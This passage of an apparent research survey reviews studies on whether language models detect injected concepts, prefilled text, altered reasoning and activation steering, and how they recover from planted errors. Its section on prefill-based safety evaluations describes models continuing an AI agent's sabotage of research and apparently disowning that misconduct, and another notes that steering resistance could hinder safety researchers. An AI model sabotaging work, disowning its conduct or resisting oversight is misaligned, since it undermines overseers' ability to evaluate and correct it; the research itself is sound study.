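Lindsey had tested for this bias in Opus 4.1 with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and injections did not produce more yes answers. This is evidence against the bias but doesn't rule it out, because a push toward "yes" can change the answer when "no" has a small lead but not when it has a large one. If "no" leads by 2 logits, a push of 3 logits gives "yes" a probability of 73%, but if "no" leads by 8, the same push gives "yes" less than 1%. Half of Lindsey's questions were about the model itself, such as whether it gets tired, and it may have answered those less firmly than the ones about spiders or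 penguins.

Naming the right concept does not prove that a model detected the injection either, since the injection also makes words related to the concept more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers better evidence by tracing how the detection arises. Injected concepts activate features shortly after the injection, and these suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No". This circuit is absent before post-training. The paper concludes that shallow confounds do not explain the detections.

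Questions that can't be answered "yes" or "no" avoid the bias towards "yes". When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected in later layers. The researchers had also told Llama in the prompt that an injection was present, so the results show that it can compare disturbances, but not that it would report one unasked.

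### Foreign style and foreign opinions

People usually alter a model's output by changing its words. Wang and colleagues' study of prefill awareness, described in the first section, measured how often models can tell. The researchers wrote 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as "tea or coffee?", and kept for each model only those it answered the same way when phrased seven different ways. They then instructed the model to argue for a particular option and used what it wrote as the text to insert. Afterwards, they asked the model to say, without reasoning first, whether its earlier output was all its own.

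When the inserted text opposed its preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of cases with altered reasoning, 35% with an altered opening and 9% with a fabricated earlier turn. It flagged none of its untouched replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the altered reasoning, with a few false positives in other conditions. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues investigated what drove these answers by having other models rewrite the inserted text in their own style while keeping its argument. They also compared text that opposed a model's preference with text that supported it. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of two outcomes for Opus 4.5. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 20% chance to 54%.

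| Change to the inserted text | Odds of flagging it | Odds of departing from its position |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites it | × 4.7 | × 1.6 |
| It opposes the model's preference | × 1.7 | × 32 |

In the analysis Wang and colleagues prefer, which allows for differences between questions, the 1.6 falls to about 1.1, with an interval that includes no effect. Style therefore mainly affected whether Opus 4.5 flagged the text, and preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewriting had no measurable effect on flagging, but opposing its preference did.

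When the model that wrote the insertions first saw five of Opus 4.5's ordinary replies, so that it could imitate their style, Opus 4.5's three detection rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. With more objectionable content, on questions about ethics and AI conduct, Opus 4.5 rejected the position in the altered reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at flagging the alteration fell from 67% to 53%. It treated the text as a leading question or as its own mistake, and in one case called its first response "overthinking".

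The reasons models give can be misleading here too. When Opus 4.5 flagged altered reasoning and explained why, it nearly always pointed to an unusual format, typically the visible tag that marked the reasoning. But an untouched reply that Wang and colleagues reproduce has the same tag, and Opus 4.5 almost never flagged untouched replies, so the tag alone can't explain its verdicts.

In other tests, the visible clues came from the testing software, which had added hidden tags to some transcripts. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat logs by 24 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. An outsider could use all these clues, so correct answers in this study are not evidence of introspection in Lindsey's sense. Models also often accept a reply as their own when outsiders have steered it. This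 happened in 25.3% of cases on average across the ten open models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026).

### Altered reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, which gives it more text to compare with an altered passage. But in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that four open reasoning models detected changes only slightly better than chance. They altered half of the models' reasoning on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, told the models that their reasoning might have been altered, and asked whether it had. Accuracy was often statistically indistinguishable from 50%, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models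 performed at chance.

The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models detect abnormal reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. One would expect this if none of the original activations remain after an edit. A model could still compare the text with the way it usually writes, but chains of thought contain so many restarts and repetitions that a missing step may not look unusual.

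In a separate test, the models were told that a change had been made and asked to find it. On general knowledge questions, they located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases, but located an irrelevant inserted step, which would stand out to any reader, in 42.5% to 89.5%. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the text before it, their accuracy at detecting whether the reasoning had changed was well below chance.

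Napa and colleagues also describe earlier, informal experiments in which two open models rarely flagged edits to their reasoning. The models were more likely to flag edits that contradicted instructions or affected a decision. The strongest commercial models may do better, but their interfaces do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

### Reactions nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researcher raised the possibility of a change, but Cetoli (2026) did not in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. While 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf". Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 question-word combinations, and three of the 19 models also labelled all the replies by majority vote.

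Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies contained a remark that a word was out of place, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer. Between 62% and 97% became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. More often, the models attributed the word to an ordinary mistake. Qwen2.5-72B, whose reply to a question about the days of the week ended in "Rowboat", apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another model blamed a typo in the user's question.

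These explanations were false but not unreasonable, since typing errors are far more common in ordinary text than secret substitutions, and nobody had told the models that a substitution was possible. The software also kept replacing "the", which corrupted any attempt to report the substitution. Qwen2.5-32B came close to the truth with "Lantern is replaced with lantern", which makes sense only if the first "lantern" stands for "the". The low rate of correct explanations is therefore partly due to how the test worked.

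Cetoli also measured each model's surprise at the eight tokens it wrote after each substitution. For every model, surprise was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token on average. The words after "the" may be harder to predict than the average word even in normal text, so a fairer baseline would be the tokens that follow "the" in the undisturbed answer.

The size of the increase was barely related to how often a model commented. gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase but flagged the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had an increase of only 0.18 nats and flagged it in 46%. This is consistent with the previous section's finding that different mechanisms produce a model's uncertainty after foreign text and its statement that someone inserted the text. The next section covers whether commenting helps a model repair its answer.

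### How the question changes the answer

How well a model appears to detect that its output was altered can depend on how it is asked. Wang and colleagues tried four follow-up questions on Opus 4.5 after altering its reasoning. Balanced accuracy was 72% with their standard question, 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and what to look for, and 96% when the model could reason first. It was below 72% when the question did not mention prefilling.

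No wording of the question was best for every model. On transcripts of software repairs, switching from a plainer question to one that named prefilling and asked for reasoning raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 54% to 78% but lowered Opus 4.5's from 80% to 52%.

One reason for this sensitivity is that a yes-or-no report depends on a threshold as well as on evidence. Suppose a passage is 20 times more likely to appear if someone inserted it than if the model wrote it. If half of all conversations contain insertions, the share that Lindsey's prompt stated for injected concepts, the probability of an insertion is 95%. If only one conversation in a thousand does, it is 2%. The same evidence therefore justifies a report only in the first case. Models may not calculate this way, but a question that mentions tampering can lower the threshold without making the model any better at distinguishing foreign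 text from its own.

Asking a model for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer shows how well it distinguishes inserted text from original text, regardless of how sure it must be before it reports an insertion. When Wang and colleagues pointed to one turn in a conversation and asked how likely it was that someone had inserted it, Opus 4.6 gave an inserted turn a higher probability than an original one about 80% of the time. But when they told 14 models to continue the same conversations, without asking about insertion, no model mentioned tampering in even 1% of its replies. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, they inserted a passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability of insertion when asked, but when told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage.

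### What a prefill-based evaluation measures

Safety researchers use prefills to put models into situations that rarely arise naturally. In one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a model receives the history of an AI agent that has been doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and must take the next step as if the history were its own. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

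The test directly measures how a model behaves after a history that someone else wrote. A high score could mean that the model would stop its own misconduct, or that it treated the history as foreign or recognised the test. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about these histories afterwards, it said that 88% were not its own. They had no comparable histories of Opus 4.5 misbehaving by itself, so the false positive rate is unknown, and the 88% may partly reflect a tendency to disown bad conduct.

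Whether the result carries over to the model's own mistakes depends on whether recognising the text changes what the model does next. In the preference experiments, rewriting the text in another style made Opus 4.5 much more likely to flag it but hardly changed whether it followed the text, which suggests flagging and following can be largely independent. But when the conversation began with a warning about prefilling, the model was 17 to 45 percentage points more likely to depart from the inserted position, so suspicion can affect behaviour once something prompts it.

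An evaluator could check for this effect by presenting the same misconduct once in the model's own style and once in another model's. If the model flags the second version more often but continues both at the same rate, its score probably doesn't result from recognizing a foreign style.

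## Recovery from planted errors and internal interference

A model that continues from a mistake may not have detected it, or may have detected it and continued anyway. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by planting a disturbance themselves, so they know where the problem begins and what a good continuation would look like. They have planted wrong statements in models' answers, misleading passages in their reasoning, and unrelated concepts in their activations.

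### The same error in two places

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may not know the right answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) controlled for this by putting the same wrong text in two places. In one condition, the model's own reply to a simple sum began "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. In the other, those words appeared in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply.

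Tsui recorded how often each model ended with the right answer and defined the *blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. A model that drops from 80% to 20% has a blind spot of 75%, and so does one that drops from 4% to 1%, so the measure doesn't show how good a model is at correcting errors overall. The test errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to real mistakes that language models had made in mathematics. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, had one of 41.4%.

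The two conditions differ both in who appears to have made the error and in where it falls in the conversation. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to write a reply, and a fresh attempt at the question can produce the right answer even if the model never checks the wrong one. When "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own reply, that reply already looks complete, and in Tsui's example the model ended its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

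Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 4.5% of cases without the added word and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in thinking mode. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but rarely started to on their own. The added word keeps the reply going, and in ordinary text "Wait" often introduces a correction. Every test item contained an error, so these accuracies don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

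Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets of model answers, the typical example contained no correction words, while in two large collections of reasoning traces the medians were 30 and 170 per example. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors from other sources.

The role also has a measurable effect inside the model. Tsui compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the error when it came from the user and when it came from the model, and averaged the difference. Steering the models towards the activations for a user's error generally made them correct themselves more often, while steering by the same amount in a random direction did little. Under very strong steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it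 corrected the error, as if its own words had come from the user. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the direction of a user's error, so it must work in another way.

For errors that models make unaided, a lack of knowledge or a failure to detect the error may matter much more. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to planted errors, most of which the models could have fixed, and is weak evidence of how often a deployed model overlooks a mistake it could correct.

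### A proposed mathematical cause

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small change in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or fades as generation continues. If hₜ stands for the activations at step t, the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in hₜ₋₁ alters hₜ. Multiplying these matrices gives the combined effect of T steps:

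F = J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

The *spectral radius* of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which F rescales changes in certain directions. If ρ is below 1, applying F again and again makes every change fade away. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a correction word works if κ, the relative size of its effect on the activations, is greater than

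κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The starting equation sets the activations at each step equal to the previous activations plus an update. This describes how a transformer passes activations from layer to layer at a single token, not how it moves from one token to the next. For the next token, the model starts from that token's embedding and uses the stored activations of all earlier tokens.

Even if the equation held, the spectral radius would be the wrong measure, because generation applies F once rather than repeatedly. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the change (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as large.

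The proof also assumes the difference it should explain, because it treats a model's own error as a change in activations and a user's error as text. Tsui planted text in both conditions. Also, an error's effect on later activations can fade without the error being corrected, since a wrong digit is still wrong even if nothing after it depends on it.

The rule for correction words also contradicts its proof. The calculation in the proof requires κ to be less than κ*, but the inequality is reversed in the theorem. When ρ is 1 or more, κ* is zero or negative, so any word should work, although this is where the blind spot supposedly arises. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is meaningless in that range. To account for "Wait", they use a model with ρ = 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026 and they estimate κ at 0.243, but by their own theorem such a model has no blind spot.

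Their measurements offer little support either. They estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two models without reasoning training, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two with such training, but any quantity that differs between the two types of model would separate them equally well. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% without intervention, the same as Tsui's figure for 14 models, but the rates they list for their own four models average about 36%.

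### Judging a bad thought and leaving it

Reasoning models often write "wait" of their own accord, which might seem to solve the problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether they can both recognise a bad passage of reasoning and abandon it. They used four kinds of passage:

- rambling that contains no information about the problem
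- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer

Five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, first judged whether such passages were helpful for questions in science, mathematics and programming. The larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. All five were poor at recognising wrong solutions, and worse at it than at solving the same questions from scratch.

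Yang and colleagues then placed the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning and let the models continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, by up to 92% of its original value. Unrelated reasoning was among the most harmful, even though the models could easily identify it when asked. When the experimenters inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

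They read 30 successful and 30 failed answers by the 70-billion-parameter model after such short insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model wrote that it had been working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its final answer, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it kept to the style and subject of the inserted text. Yet in 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked a step in the unrelated problem and not whether it was solving the right one. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are therefore weak evidence that a model has detected what is wrong.

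Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −0.05 to +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

The models were already poor at detecting wrong solutions. They could detect unrelated reasoning when asked whether the passage addressed the given question or a different one, but this request identified the fault for them, and they received no such request while reasoning. The result shows that they did not use an ability they had, but it does not show whether anything in their activations registered the mismatch at the time.

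### Where the distraction comes, and how long it is

In that experiment, the foreign passage came before the models had written any reasoning of their own. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, also inserted distractions after the models had begun reasoning. They tested 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on problems the models normally solved. They cut off a model's reasoning at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, added the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem, and let the model continue. The inserted text was in the model's own style, so the model could recognize it only by its subject.

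Average accuracy fell to 74.9% on mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, and to 59.1% on the corresponding programming problems. Skill at ordinary problems did not predict recovery.

| Model | Average score on mathematics benchmarks | Right answers after a distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
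| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

Distractions at the very start did the most damage, much more than those at the 20% mark. Models usually begin by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning. Recovery then rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which improved but stayed below 60%. The restatement added no information, since the question was already in the prompt, but it may have helped by giving the reasoning a subject to return to.

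Some foreign text is useful, so models should not ignore all of it. Li and Goyal gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that the ten solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, no model scored above 9.2%. On each model's own set of hard problems, the average score was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the right answer.

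In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found much better recovery. They made seven kinds of change at five points in the reasoning of nine open models. The changes included inserting wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and the opening of unrelated reasoning. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. It was generally better in larger models and worse after early changes.

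The length of the disturbance probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of von Recum and colleagues' changes affected a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a solution. Both groups usually kept some of the model's own reasoning, unlike Yang and colleagues. A model seems to recover more easily when most of the prefix still relates to the original problem.

Recovering from random characters and misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its content, accuracy fell and the remaining reasoning became shorter. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt. Such expressions were more common after other kinds of change and seemed to help models recover. Doubt may therefore help after a local error, even if it is sometimes about the wrong thing, as in Yang and colleagues' failed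 cases.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also recover without any visible correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In one case, the error led the model to conclude that the answer was $20, but its final reply gave the correct answer, $18.

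Three distilled R1 models silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, and openly corrected it in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

To test whether the models were ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again in the final reply, Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. Silent corrections still occurred. They also compared activations during correct final answers that followed corrupted reasoning with those that followed clean reasoning, and used the average difference as a steering direction. Adding this direction made models better at finding errors, and subtracting it made them worse. The activations therefore seem to contain a signal that influences error detection, even though no sign of detection appeared in the visible reasoning.

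Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. Phan and colleagues reported it in at most 1.9% of all answers, but this figure exaggerates the contrast because most of the unaltered reasoning was correct and needed no recovery. When R1-8B's reasoning about a grade-school problem ended in a wrong answer, its final reply was right about 11% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for the other models. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that a model's own errors are concentrated on problems it finds hard, while many planted errors are in problems it can solve.

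### Failures that nobody planted

Another way to study a model's own failures is to go back to the point just before the mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on competition mathematics. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked where the reasoning became invalid. More than 85% of these points came in the first 30% of the text, and the reasoning that followed was often coherent but rested on the error.

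Zhu and colleagues then kept the text up to the last valid step and sampled several new continuations. In a little over 20% of failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model could therefore solve some of the problems it had failed, and had gone wrong by chance. But this was not recovery, because the new continuations started from text that did not contain the error. One success among several attempts is also an easy standard to meet. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

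The model's entropy rose sharply at the step where the reasoning went wrong and stayed higher on average in invalid steps. This counts as detection in the weaker sense, since a program could read the signal, but the model usually continued the faulty reasoning anyway. Entropy can also rise at a difficult choice that turns out well, so a rise alone does not identify an error.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied how often models recover from their own failures without help. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 answers from 15 small models and measured how often an answer was right even though its reasoning contained at least one failure, such as an invalid inference. On mathematics problems, the share was 40.8% for thinking models and 17.8% for ordinary ones. On a test of logical reasoning, thinking models had the lower share, 11.1% against 24.5%.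 These figures overstate genuine recovery because lucky guesses, which are right by definition, were counted as failures.

Among answers that contained a failure, those in which the model revised an earlier step were correct 39 percentage points more often. Although revision and doubt often occur together in a chain of thought, answers that expressed uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often across all the tests, probably in part because hard problems produce both doubt and mistakes.

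### Steering a model off topic

All these disturbances are in the text, where a model can read them. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the activations instead. They asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. They took the concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

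Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped and started again. In one example, it was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering promoted the concept of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation, though it mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75.

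The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of steered runs, and in 3.8% of all runs its last attempt scored higher than its first. Steering with directions derived from Wikipedia articles, without an autoencoder, gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in fewer than 1% of runs. The five models differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the figures leave out any silent return to the topic.

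Without steering, the model never restarted in 7,892 runs. This shows that steering causes the restarts, but not how. The unsteered answers were also on topic, so the model had nothing to correct. A restart could be a response to the disturbed activations or to the irrelevant words they produced.

To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of runs. With steering on and no prefill, the rate for the same questions was only 2% to 3%, partly because this comparison left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model's "wait" is not evidence that it has detected the interference in its activations.

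Restarting and improving are separate steps, and the third column of this table shows how often a restart led to a better answer.

| Condition | Runs with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 51% | 3.8% |
| Steered, 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 51% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 53% | 4.2% |
| Steered, with an instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 47% | 14.8% |
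| Not steered, off-topic prefill | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% | about 7–13% |

The model usually failed to restart. When it did, continued steering made recovery harder. About half of restarts succeeded under steering, whatever else the experimenters changed, compared with almost all once the steering stopped.

### Staying on topic while the steering continues

After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering still pushes it away. The correction may help, because on-topic words in the prefix make further on-topic words more likely. This would be the useful counterpart of self-conditioning, in which errors in the prefix lead to more errors.

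McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes in which the model had recovered, comparing the relevance scores of three kinds of text written under steering. Text with no prefix scored 8.7. Text that continued an on-topic prefix scored 30.4; the model had written this prefix without steering, and it was the same length as the corrected passage. The model's actual text after its correction scored 54.5. Compared with no prefix, the on-topic prefix was associated with a gain of 21.8 points and the model's own correction with a gain of 45.8, or 2.1 times as much.

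On-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from internal processes that become active when the model corrects itself. Selection may also contribute, because the actual passages came from successful episodes, while the continuations of the unsteered prefix were new samples that could succeed or fail.

To look for an internal mechanism behind restarts, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled answers among questions and found 26 features that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them.

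Calling them off-topic detectors would be an overstatement, because about half of the 26 responded no more strongly to off-topic text than to on-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered the share of runs with a restart from 9.6% to 5.9%. The number of runs that improved fell from 12 to 9 out of almost 240 in each condition, which is too small a difference to mean much.

A simple instruction had a larger effect than removing the features. McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. The restart rate rose to 31.7% and the rate of improved answers to 14.8%, but the share of restarts that succeeded hardly changed. The instruction may have made the model check its text more often, or it may only have made phrases such as "wait, that's not right" more likely.

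### When resistance works against safety

Resistance to steering could protect a model from an attacker who manipulates its activations, and telling the model to monitor itself would be an easy way to strengthen that resistance. But safety researchers also use steering, for example to make a model more truthful. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with such uses, because the model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering.

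The experiments did not test steering towards honesty or towards harmful content, and the risk may differ between the two. Steering towards body positions produces text that obviously fails to answer the question, which can be enough to trigger a restart. Steering towards honesty may produce an answer that fits the question, which gives the model less to react to. Without the added instruction, more than 96% of steered runs showed no explicit recovery, so resistance would not have been a dependable defence, and in most runs it would not have obstructed helpful steering.

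## Training and generation methods that help a model return

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so researchers have trained models starting from bad states. Models also can't delete their mistakes during ordinary generation, so researchers have given them a command for going back, or let a separate program edit the context. Either the model, an answer checker or another program has to detect the failure, depending on the method.

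### Training from bad states

Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. At each position during training, the model receives at random either the real previous word or one it has sampled itself, and the share of sampled words rises as training goes on. This trains the model on states that its own sampling produces, but the model may learn the wrong way to continue from them, because the target is still the next word of the original document. If the document reads "She drank tea" and the model samples "quickly" in place of "drank", training still rewards "tea", and so teaches the model to write "She quickly tea".

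Reinforcement learning has no such fixed target, because a grader scores whatever the model writes. But a model that already solves most of its training problems seldom reaches a bad state, and it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts contains no failure about 85% of the time. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses these rare failures as starting points.

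In one experiment, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times each. On 2,147 of the problems, it gave between one and seven wrong answers. The researchers took one wrong answer to each of these, cut it at every tenth of its length from 10% to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They kept the prefix whose share of correct continuations was closest to half, because scores vary most there. If p is the probability of success, the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.99. During training, the model started from the question and the chosen prefix. The reward applied only to what it wrote next, so it did not learn to make the original mistake.

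This training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the failed beginnings gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, moderately hard problems gave 44.0%.

Kim and colleagues tested recovery directly on 131 other problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the beginning of one of its own wrong answers and, separately, from the beginning of one of its own right answers. The table gives accuracy when models continued from the first 30% of the answer.

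| Training | From the question alone | After a misleading start | After a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, no failed beginnings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New, moderately hard problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings, chosen cut | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed beginnings, always cut at half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

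Every model did worse as the misleading start grew from 10% towards 90% of the failed answer, but the two models trained on failed beginnings stayed ahead throughout. They also gained less from a correct start. Replacing a misleading start with a correct one raised accuracy by 32 points for the original model but only about 19 for the model with chosen cuts. A model that ignored its earlier reasoning would show no difference, so the training seems to have made the model rely less on its earlier reasoning, whether right or wrong. Some of the trained models' advantage could also come from the test, because each model faced its own mistakes and theirs may have been milder.

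An answer checker identifies failures during training, but afterwards the model has to recover unaided. The method adds no computation when the model is in use. Preparing the data took 3.3 billion tokens to find the failures and 1.9 billion to choose where to cut them. Cutting every wrong answer at half its length avoids the second step and gave almost the same benchmark average, 44.3%. Further training on the old failures eventually stopped helping, but training on new ones collected from the improved model raised the average to 45.0%. Kim and colleagues tested one small model, and their recovery test used the same kind of failure as the training, so it does not show whether the model would recover better from other kinds, such as an inserted passage about a different problem.

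Video generation has a similar problem. Many video models produce a few seconds at a time and continue from frames they have already generated, so blur and colour shifts get worse from clip to clip. In *Stable Video Infinity*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training only on clean frames. They point out that image-restoration models of the same general design can remove blur and colour shifts because their training includes damaged images. A large video model should therefore be able to learn to do this too.

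Li and colleagues' method, error recycling, stores the difference between the model's estimate of a clip and the real clip. It later adds these stored errors to clean training inputs while keeping the real clip as the target. Some inputs stay clean so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. They report that the resulting model can extend videos indefinitely without extra computation per clip, though any test covers only a finite length.

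A fixed target works better for video than it did in scheduled sampling. A slightly blurred frame should usually lead to the same next frame as a sharp one, so the real clip is still the right target. In text, a wrong word or digit often changes what should come next, so training needs either an expert's continuation from that point, as in DAgger, or a score for whatever the model writes.

### A command for going back

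A model trained to continue from bad states can still only add text. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, gave models three commands: add a numbered step, give a final answer, or backtrack to an earlier step and state a reason. When a model backtracks, the surrounding program deletes everything after the step the model named.

The models first train on correct solutions. They then explore from partial solutions while an exact checker marks steps that break the rules or reach a dead end. Each failed branch becomes a training example in which the right response is to return to the step where the branch began. Exploration starts near the end of a solution, where few steps remain, and gradually moves back to the beginning. How far the model goes back matters because returning a single step may leave it in a branch that cannot lead to a solution, while returning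 too far discards useful work.

In what Beresnev and colleagues call *reset* mode, the program deletes the failed branch and leaves no sign of the failure. The prefix is then the same as before, so the model gives every next step the same probability as before. If it took the wrong branch with probability 0.9, it will need ten more attempts on average to choose differently. With greedy decoding, it would repeat the mistake forever unless something changed the choice, such as a higher temperature or training that favours unvisited options.

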